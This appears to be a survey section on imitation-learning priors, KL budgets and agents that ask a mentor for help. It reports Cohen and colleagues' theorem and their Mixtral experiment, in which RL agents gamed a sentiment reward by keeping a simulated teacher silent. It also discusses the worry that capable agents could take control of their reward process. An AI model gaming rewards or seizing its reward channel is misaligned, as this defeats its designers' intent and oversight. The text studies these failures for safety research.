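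Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gets this spread by adding a fixed amount of random noise to the expert's actions during recording, which shows the imitator how the expert corrects small errors. The expert doesn't have to answer questions afterwards, but the real machine has to carry out the noisy actions. With action chunking, as with SPiRL's skills, the robot can't react partway through a sequence of actions.

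Exponential growth is a worst case that many tasks don't come close to. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, and its imitator coped with longer episodes. But their guarantee, like the others so far, assumes that the imitator works in the same environment as the demonstrator and starts from the same kinds of state.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

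An agent that seeks reward can exploit the errors that an imitator makes by accident in unfamiliar states. In the example with 14,000 recordings, Foster and colleagues' theory bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator and the demonstrator at about 0.0024, so in up to 0.24% of episodes the imitator might do something the demonstrator never does. That is a very good imitation for most purposes, but a KL budget of about 6 nats, the logarithm of 1/0.0024, would allow an agent to do the undemonstrated thing in every episode.

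The designer can't control the divergence that matters, KL(agent ‖ demonstrator). A KL limit keeps KL(agent ‖ prior) small, and maximum likelihood tends to make KL(demonstrator ‖ prior) small, but even together these don't ensure that the agent stays close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example of one action that the demonstrator never takes. If the prior and the agent both take it 0.5% of the time, the agent's divergence from the prior is zero and the demonstrator's is about 0.005 nats, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points near a third are near each other.

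In familiar situations, more recordings would reduce that 0.5%. The main argument of Cohen and colleagues is about situations where they would not:

1. When something happens that is unlike anything in the recordings, a careful imitator doesn't know what the demonstrator would do. It has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would in fact never take.
2. It gives more of this probability to behaviour that is simple to describe.
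3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple to describe, however elaborate the actions turn out to be.
4. An agent that seeks reward can therefore switch to such behaviour at a small cost in KL divergence.

The imitator in this argument is Bayesian. It considers many hypotheses about the demonstrator, each a program that predicts the next action. A hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It loses weight whenever it predicts badly. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. When the hypotheses include every computable rule, this method is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can run.

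The office-cleaning robot's recordings might not include a power cut. One hypothesis is that cleaners clean in the usual way. Another is that they clean in the usual way until the first power cut and from then on do whatever earns the robot the most reward. The second is absurd, but it fits every recording as well as the first. Its only disadvantage is its extra length, so it still has its initial share of the weight when the power fails.

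### The theorem on novel situations

Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U for the agent's utility function, which in this case adds up its rewards, and h for the history so far. Suppose an unprecedented event E has just happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any target v below the highest expected utility available, some policy π beats the target and satisfies

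$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\ <\ d+K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\beta(h)\bigr)\quad\text{bits}$$

Here β is the Bayesian imitator, β(h) is the probability it assigned to the history, and d is a constant for the code that combines the pieces. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is the total over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is.

The proof follows the power-cut example. Every hypothesis about the demonstrator has a twin that makes the same predictions until E and then predicts reward-seeking actions. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound. Because E has never happened before, no recording distinguishes a hypothesis from its twin, so the twins together still have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy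 gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking twins a probability of about one in a billion. A KL budget of 21 nats lets the agent follow them with certainty from the power cut onwards, and a budget of 10 nats lets it do so about half the time. This is true even if the real demonstrators would never behave that way. If the designer knew such demonstrators' policy exactly, a KL limit relative to it would rule out the behaviour completely.

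The bound restricts strange behaviour that takes many bits to describe. A twin that needs 1,000 extra bits uses 693 nats, far more than a designer is likely to allow. But "maximise reward" takes very few bits to describe, so the bound restricts it much less. Cohen and colleagues are especially worried about agents capable enough to recognise that they could get the most reward by taking control of the process that provides it.

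The theorem does not give a designer a safe number of nats. The program lengths depend on the programming language, and nobody can compute the shortest ones. The last term is also awkward because it involves the probability of the agent's entire history. One can choose v to make the product a round number, but the target may then fall slightly short of the best available value. As with the heavy-tailed rewards discussed earlier, the theorem shows that a bad policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find it.

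### Why more data helps so slowly

With more recordings, fewer events are unprecedented, and those that remain take longer to describe, so K(E) rises and a designer could safely allow a larger budget. Cohen and colleagues ask the reader to compare the simplest thing that happened to them for the first time in the past month with the simplest from their second month of life. The recent one will probably take more words to describe, but not many more.

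They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses only the simplest kind of event, the arrival of a particular time step. There is always a later step with a short description, such as "step one trillion".

Some of these events may lie beyond the agent's lifetime, but it never has to wait very long for one that is nearly as simple. There is always a power of two between step t and step 2t, and naming it takes only its exponent. After a billion steps the exponent is about 30, which takes around 5 bits to write down. After a billion billion steps it is about 60, which takes around 6 bits. A billion times as much data therefore adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, to the description of such an event.

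In practice, a designer would hope that no imitator gives much weight to the hypothesis that people start behaving differently at step 2^30. But ordinary unfamiliar situations are common. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model released in 2023, to test whether real language models behave this way. This was the experiment in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing. The base version of Mixtral, trained only to predict text, served as the imitation prior and also generated the student's lines. A second model, DistilBERT, scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached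 256 tokens (words or fragments of words).

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and could not make it work. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the rest.

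The 20-nat agents used most of their budget in the first few turns. A teacher is unlikely to start a conversation with silence, but after a few blank turns Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the remaining budget. An empty reply from the student scored 0.5. The agents also used some of the budget on a one-off switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. The 10-nat budget was too small for the agents to change the spacing or reliably keep the student quiet, but they still used nearly all of it moving towards silence.

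Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

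The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. So the agents with more freedom behaved worse and more simply. After seeing a few turns, an observer could easily have predicted the rest, although hardly anyone would have expected this behaviour from a teacher beforehand.

If a policy always does something that the prior does in only one of 22,000 conversations, its divergence from the prior is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent's divergence from real human conversation is probably above 10 nats, even though its divergence from Mixtral is not. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how often teachers stay silent in any collection of human text.

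They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. The lower average divergence therefore did not bring the agents' behaviour closer to Mixtral's in this respect.

The experiment supports most of the argument but not all of it. Silence is simple and probably earns the most reward in this setting, but its simplicity doesn't result from earning the most reward, so the claim that reward-maximising behaviour has a short description remains untested. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues describe both the model and the training as too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Finally, the agent created the odd situation itself by leaving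 its first lines blank, so the experiment didn't test its response to an unprecedented event.

### Whether pure imitation is dangerous

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an imitator with no reward to seek is much less worrying. They consider an advanced system that is trained only to predict what a person would do and then acts on its predictions. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they gained it. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one.

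Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. The one closest to the theorem on novel situations is the "simplicity of optimality" argument, which they attribute to the AI researcher David Krueger. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger reasons that a flexible model with a bias toward simplicity, trained on human decisions, should end up approximating the process behind them, which includes planning. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the rest of the argument, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". The simpler idea will fit some of the imitator's recordings, and the imitator will act on it in similar situations. The argument's last premise is that the best possible way to achieve almost anything involves first taking control of everyone who might interfere.

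Cohen and Hutter reject the two middle steps. No recorded human behaviour is optimal in the sense the argument needs. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper or spend years making smaller computer chips, but nobody first takes over the world to make sure they succeed. The argument seems plausible only because it treats ordinary competence and total control as the same thing. Even if a few recordings did look optimal, the imitator's model has to fit all the recordings, and a model in which people act like perfect planners in a few specific situations but like ordinary humans nearly everywhere else would be needlessly complicated.

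A defender of Krueger's argument could reply that neural networks don't weigh every hypothesis at once. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns how lazily and cautiously people plan, and it would be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change that would help the model fit the data better. This answer is more reassuring about a fully trained network than about one put to use early, and it applies only where there are data to correct the model.

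A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post on the same idea, worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case a faithful imitation wouldn't be either. There are no recordings of a person with the power to dominate everyone else. Cohen and Hutter's claim is only about extinction, not ordinary accidents or the extra ones caused by compounding error.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that if a system can't match a person exactly, its behaviour depends on how it approximates that goal. He thinks one sensible response is to use maximisation instead, for example by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and training the system to score highly. But the system is then seeking reward again, so the safety argument for pure imitation no longer applies.

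### Sampling from an imitator and optimising against it

Both papers are right, even though one relies on the hypothesis that people act normally until some new event and then pursue reward, while the other dismisses such patchwork hypotheses as too complicated to matter. A hypothesis can be too improbable to matter when the system samples its actions but still matter a great deal when the system optimises.

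In the 30-bit example, a pure imitator that samples from its predictions will start to pursue reward after the power cut about once in a billion times. If the designer generates 1,000 candidate plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, the probability can rise to about one in a million. It can reach 51% with a KL budget of 10 nats and 100% with 21 nats. All four cases use the same imitation prior and differ only in how much optimization can raise the probability of the prior's least likely predictions.

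Optimisation also changes which situations come up. A sampling imitator meets new events by chance, whereas a reward-seeking agent can save its budget for a suitable event or cause one, as the silent teacher did. Good imitation of people, even over any number of ordinary test runs, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work as a limit on another agent.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the prior so that, under uncertainty, it triggers a request for the demonstrator's help instead of spreading its probability over guesses.

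### Whether rewards extend further than habits

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation does worse than reward in new situations. The commenter argued that a designer who can extrapolate from past rewards to future ones can probably also extrapolate from past normal behaviour to normal behaviour now. Another replied that rewards extend further, because it is easy to reward an agent for winning a game of chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if it does so by steps no person would think of.

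The reply is right that a limit tied to human habits is least useful for tasks where people have no habits, and those may be the tasks for which people most want a capable machine. Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back superhuman performance.

This doesn't mean the reward can replace the limit on exploration. A cure for malaria is easy to recognise as a good outcome, but a reward for it leaves out everything else people care about, and unfamiliar methods are the most likely to damage those other things. The sentiment score in the teacher experiment also applied to empty replies, with poor results.

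Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which someone changes a picture very slightly to fool a classifier as badly as possible. The commenter suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, both word by word and in a summary of the whole. Each blank turn might pass the word-by-word check, but a one-line summary of the conversation would show that the teacher never answered. The commenter thought one would have to test whether a KL penalty on summaries would catch such cases in general.

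## Theorems for agents that ask the demonstrator for help

An imitator that has learned from a cleaner must guess what the cleaner would do the first time the power goes out, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that guess. No guess is needed if the agent can ask a mentor, a demonstrator who stays available and can choose an action on request. The mentor's time is limited, so a useful theorem has to show that asking keeps the agent safe and that the agent asks less and less often.

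### Why an agent that never restarts needs a mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action a earns 1 point at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

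Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it restarts after each episode. Abbeel and Ng's loop and SOOPER both use restarts. In Kosoy's two worlds, one request for help is enough if the mentor knows which action is safe.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter considers many world-models. Each is a program that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. As in the Bayesian imitator, a model that predicts badly loses weight. At each step, the agent does the following:

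1. Keep the models with the most weight, adding them in order until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
2. Find each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world.
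4. Let the mentor act if this figure exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

Suppose an agent has three models with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the last predicts that putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet will end all reward. The agent discards that model if β = 0.95, but if β = 0.97 it keeps all three and doesn't put the mop in the outlet.

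The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor may:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the initial weight of the true world-model μ, and c_E is the initial weight of a twin of μ, divided by w(μ). The twin makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin always stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds an action with a better worst case or lets the mentor act. A similar twin caused the trouble for the Bayesian imitator, whose hypotheses about people could start predicting reward-seeking after a new event.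 In this case the twin is a hypothesis about the world, and it makes the agent cautious.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, as long as a computer can check for E within time and memory limits that the designer chooses. But β may have to be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor would from the same point, and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero. They give no convergence rate for either result.

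The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would also leave it to the mentor to cause simple good events for the first time. The theorem covers only the last step before an event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent chooses heads more than half the time however high β is, so an observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices are biased. With β close to 1, the theorem implies that the agent almost certainly won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99%. The mentor will therefore usually make that choice, by an ordinary coin flip, after the agent has produced nearly all the evidence.

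### Making novelty look expensive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result from a simpler agent. The agent maximises ordinary Bayesian expected reward, but its models allow for a reward of −L, far below the real rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, according to its models, could lose a lot.

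Suppose L is 999, a familiar routine earns 0.9 per step, and a new scheme could earn 1 per step. The agent will keep to its routine if it sees more than a one-in-10,000 chance that the scheme leads to −999 per step from then on. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, which happens here when even the routine seems to carry a 0.2% chance of disaster.

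The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are nearly as good as the best mentor's would be from the same point. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has.

In the theorem, a random takeover by a mentor begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

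### An imitator that underestimates every action

An agent can also ask for help without pursuing any reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines an imitator that assigns weights to many models of the demonstrator. It considers only the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

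Suppose a cleaning robot finds a puddle and takes two models seriously, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4:

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Cloth | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ask | – | – | – | 0.5 |

If A is the true model, the demonstrator never vacuums up water. The Bayesian average still gives this action a 4% probability, which an optimiser could exploit. The cautious imitator never takes the action itself, and when it asks for help, the demonstrator doesn't take it either.

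Only the demonstrator's own choices change the weights. If the demonstrator picks the mop, A's weight rises to 0.84 and B's falls to 0.16. With α = 0.1, a second mop reduces B's weight to about 0.05, and the imitator stops considering B and stops asking. This could be a mistake, because a demonstrator who follows B picks the mop twice in a row 4% of the time. The probability that the true model always stays in consideration is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If B is the true model, this lower bound is only 75% with α = 0.1. Lowering α to 0.004 raises the bound to 99%, but B then drops out only after the demonstrator picks the mop five times in a row.

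Write θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of actions. The bound on asking is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

A finite total means that the asking probability θ_t tends to zero, but it does not limit the number of requests. If θ_t fell as 1/√t, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

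Asking also distorts behaviour slightly. In the puddle example with A true, the robot chooses the cloth itself 30% of the time. It asks the demonstrator half the time, and the demonstrator picks the cloth in 30% of those cases, which adds 15 percentage points. The cloth is therefore used 45% of the time, compared with 30% under the demonstrator alone. At any step, an action can be up to 1 + θ_t times as likely as under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over time.

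Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event is unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator. The required probability can be extremely small. With three actions, α = 0.004, w = 0.4 and 1,000 steps, the demonstrator's probability has to be about 10^(−300,000) for the theorem to guarantee that the imitator's is below 1%. The theorem does show that the imitator's probability tends to zero as the demonstrator's does, and it requires neither restarts nor a limit on how bad the event is.

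### The travel agency test

The imitator did far better in a toy test than the bounds require. In the test, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by saying whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if the recommendations become 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one the client prefers.

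In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so it asked about roughly 4% of their requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about 10^50.

The test shows that the method can save most of the demonstrator's work in a problem small enough to calculate exactly. But the case was easy, because the demonstrator was one of the models and each recommendation did not affect which client wrote next. Errors therefore had little chance to compound.

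### Using the cautious imitator as a KL anchor

Cohen and colleagues proposed this imitator as the prior for a reward-seeking agent, to repair the weakness they had found in Bayesian priors. As long as the true model of the demonstrator stays in consideration, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the prior's probabilities can only raise the agent's divergence from it, so

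$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$$

Any policy that meets a KL budget relative to the imitator therefore meets the same budget relative to the demonstrator. In the puddle example, a policy that is certain to vacuum has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the Bayesian average, but an infinite divergence from the cautious imitator. The KL budget still has the gaps it has when the demonstrator is known, so the agent can still make rare events common.

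The drawback is that the agent sometimes can't act at all. The imitator's probabilities for the puddle add up to 0.5, so every policy that always acts uses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the budget at that step. Even copying demonstrator A exactly uses 0.88 nats. An agent with less than 0.69 nats left has to decline to act at least some of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving interrupted episodes zero reward, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows. When it doesn't, they suggest that the agent ask a person, if one is available.

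### Which actions are safe to take alone

Kosoy's agent uses its mentor to learn which actions are safe, and can then do better than the mentor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed number of steps. It treats the policy's next action as safe if the mentor might take it in the current state under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. Otherwise it lets the mentor choose.

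The agent approaches optimal reward if the mentor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability, even if the mentor is usually mediocre. If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its requests for help rises only tenfold. However, the regret bound, which limits the reward lost compared with the best policy, grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it is informative only for planning horizons of more than 10^12 steps, unless a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is very small.

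Kosoy's safety check is a support limit, so it is vulnerable to rare human errors, as other support limits are. A mentor who has any chance of turning into oncoming traffic violates its assumption about the mentor, and if the agent's hypotheses represent that mentor accurately, the agent will classify the turn as safe.

### Learning from similar situations

A finite list of states is unrealistic for a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead describe each situation by n numbers. They assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent's goal is to get through all T steps without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that can't be repaired.

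Similarity alone does not make this possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero can face a problem like their counterexample, in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes the situation and the range is divided into many sections, each with its own correct action. If the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks for help 1,000 times, at least 90% of the sections never get a request, so it has to guess there and is wrong half the time. With the extra risk equal to the distance, each wrong guess has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent roughly a one-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor always avoids it.

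A positive result is possible under the further assumption that the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent learns this rule from the mentor's answers. It asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take its proposed action in a nearby situation. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake minor. Over a long enough run, the agent's total chance of catastrophe is therefore barely higher than the mentor's.

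Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently, so the comparison counts all the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. The guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen compare rewards from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap can match the mentor while receiving no reward. Both pairs of researchers rely on separate safety theorems to show that the agent avoids traps.

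In the 2025 version, the average shortfall and the rate of asking both tend to zero, but slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe. Over T steps, the number of requests grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this gives about 32,000 requests in a million steps for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, the rate of asking would fall to 1% only after about 10^44 steps.

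| Agent | Main assumptions | How asking declines | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | True world and mentor among the models | Probability tends to zero, at no stated rate | Simple events the agent causes for the first time |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | True world among the models | Random takeovers begin with probability t^(−1/3) | The same, and reward lost to the best mentor |
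| Cautious imitator (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) | Demonstrator among the models | Cubed probabilities have a finite sum | Events unlikely under the demonstrator |
| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | Finitely many hypotheses and a mentor who avoids traps | Requests grow as the fourth root of the planning horizon | Reward lost to the best policy |
| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues) | Similar situations have similar safe actions, and the mentor's rule is learnable | Requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Catastrophes, and reward lost to the mentor |

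### When the true demonstrator is not among the models

The cautious imitator can become confident in a wrong model. Suppose the person in the puddle example always uses the cloth, which neither model predicts. With α = 0.004, model A drops out after seven requests. Only B is left, so there can be no disagreement between models and the robot never asks again. It then mops 20% of the time and vacuums up water 10% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any computer model of a real demonstrator will be somewhat wrong, and hope that further research can relax the assumption that one of the models is correct.

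Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds, but it has to measure exactly how far each situation is from earlier ones. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If the measure gives almost no distance between a wet floor and a dry floor, the agent won't ask for help when it should.

### When the mentor is fallible or absent

The theorems do not bound the harm a mentor does. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only has to act safely needs less skill than a supervisor who must recognise and block every dangerous plan. But the mentor takes over in situations the agent has helped to create, and may have no safe action left, like a safe driver who is handed the wheel at high speed on an icy bend.

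Mentors are also expensive, and one person can't watch thousands of robots. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent can learn cautiously at the edges of what it knows. If every input is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to start learning. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, so it could suit a recommendation system, which can decline to answer, but not a car in the fast lane, which has to keep choosing actions. SOOPER uses an automatic fallback instead of a person, but the designer has to know a safe policy in advance.

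### Approximations that computers can run

The general versions of the pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator weigh too many models for anyone to run them. An obvious substitute is an agent that uses an ensemble, a handful of separately trained networks, and asks for help whenever they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier experiments in which imitators asked for help when an ensemble disagreed or when their predicted error was high. These imitators did well with few requests, but always in environments that restart. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. As with SOOPER's networks, all of them may make the same mistake, and then the agent won't ask for help.

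Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses what remains of such guarantees when a learned predictor replaces the ideal Bayesian one. Let η be the learned predictor's average extra error over a training episode, in bits. If rewards for an episode total between 0 and 1, the learned predictor's estimate of a policy's value differs from the ideal one by at most

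$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

Here δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the training data did. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most about 0.08. An agent that hands control to its mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold could allow for this error by raising the threshold.

The allowance is hardest to make in rare situations, where asking matters most. The average error of 0.001 bits might come entirely from one history that occurs in one of every 1,000 training episodes. The error in that history would be a full bit, and even with c = 1 and δ = 0 the bound would be about 0.59, too loose to show whether the agent should ask. Suwandi proves that this penalty for rare histories is unavoidable. Another counterexample shows that an approximate agent can agree with the ideal agent about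 when to ask and still fail to avoid events that the ideal agent avoids.

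## Robot and simulation experiments on learning speed and accidents

No real robot fully meets the assumptions of these theorems, so designers also need experiments. Most experiments with imitation priors measure how quickly the robot learns. A few count accidents, and hardly any measure whether the robot moves naturally. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may learn fast while knocking things over, or avoid every accident by hardly moving.

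### Learning speed in simulation

Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on a simulated robot arm whose only input was a 48 by 48 pixel colour image of the scene. The reward was 1 for completing a task, such as putting a can in a pan, and 0 otherwise. They trained the prior on their 50,000 scripted runs, none of which involved the test objects. Soft actor-critic made no progress on any task when it started from scratch with random trials, and it made progress on only two when it started from a Gaussian policy trained to copy the recorded behaviour. PARROT learned all the tasks, though it still needed thousands of trials to succeed reliably.

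Two other methods began with about the same success rate as PARROT but levelled off much earlier. Unlike PARROT's, their generative models do not guarantee that the agent can take every action, and Singh and colleagues attribute PARROT's later progress to this flexibility. Limiting exploration more tightly may therefore reduce final performance somewhat.

PARROT's flexibility helped little when the recordings lacked a necessary skill. A prior trained on picking up and placing objects also helped with tasks that needed only grasping. But with a prior trained only on grasping, the arm almost never succeeded at placing objects, because the recordings never showed the gripper opening.

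Bagatella and colleagues trained their state-free prior, SFP, on 4,000 simple trajectories of 500 steps each and compared its exploration with uniform exploration over 20 random runs. In an empty maze, SFP covered 96% of the space, compared with 33% for uniform exploration. For a robot arm, SFP covered 36%, compared with 14% for uniform exploration.

In the learning tests, a version of PARROT almost immediately solved the tasks it had recordings of. It helped little on unfamiliar tasks, where SFP did much better on average. SFP could not supply missing skills either, and tasks that required grasping remained an open problem when the recordings showed only reaching.

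Bagatella and colleagues also added a constant error to the sensor readings of simulated walking robots, as a miscalibrated sensor might. PARROT's prior was nearly optimal without the error, but the robots' performance fell sharply as the error grew. SFP was weaker at first but mostly kept its performance. The study measured only reward, so it does not show how often robots fell while following a prior that was given wrong readings.

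Bagatella and colleagues summarise the SPiRL tests as showing that the learned prior was crucial for guiding the agent's choice of skills. The PARROT and SFP studies did not measure accidents, and Singh and colleagues leave safe exploration to future work. PARROT's reward does not penalise an arm for knocking over a vase on its way to the can.

### Diffusion steering on real robots

Running thousands of trials on a real robot is rarely practical. DSRL, which leaves a diffusion policy unchanged and learns what noise to feed it, needs far fewer. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy for a real Franka arm on ten human demonstrations of picking up a cube and putting it in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with this policy, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 episodes of practice with DSRL.

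The comparison algorithm, RLPD, had the same ten demonstrations and the same amount of practice, but succeeded in none of its 10 attempts. It failed every time even when a person occasionally corrected the robot during training. RLPD adds the demonstrations to the experience it learns from, but its policy starts untrained. Its early trials are therefore close to random, whereas DSRL's already resemble the demonstrations.

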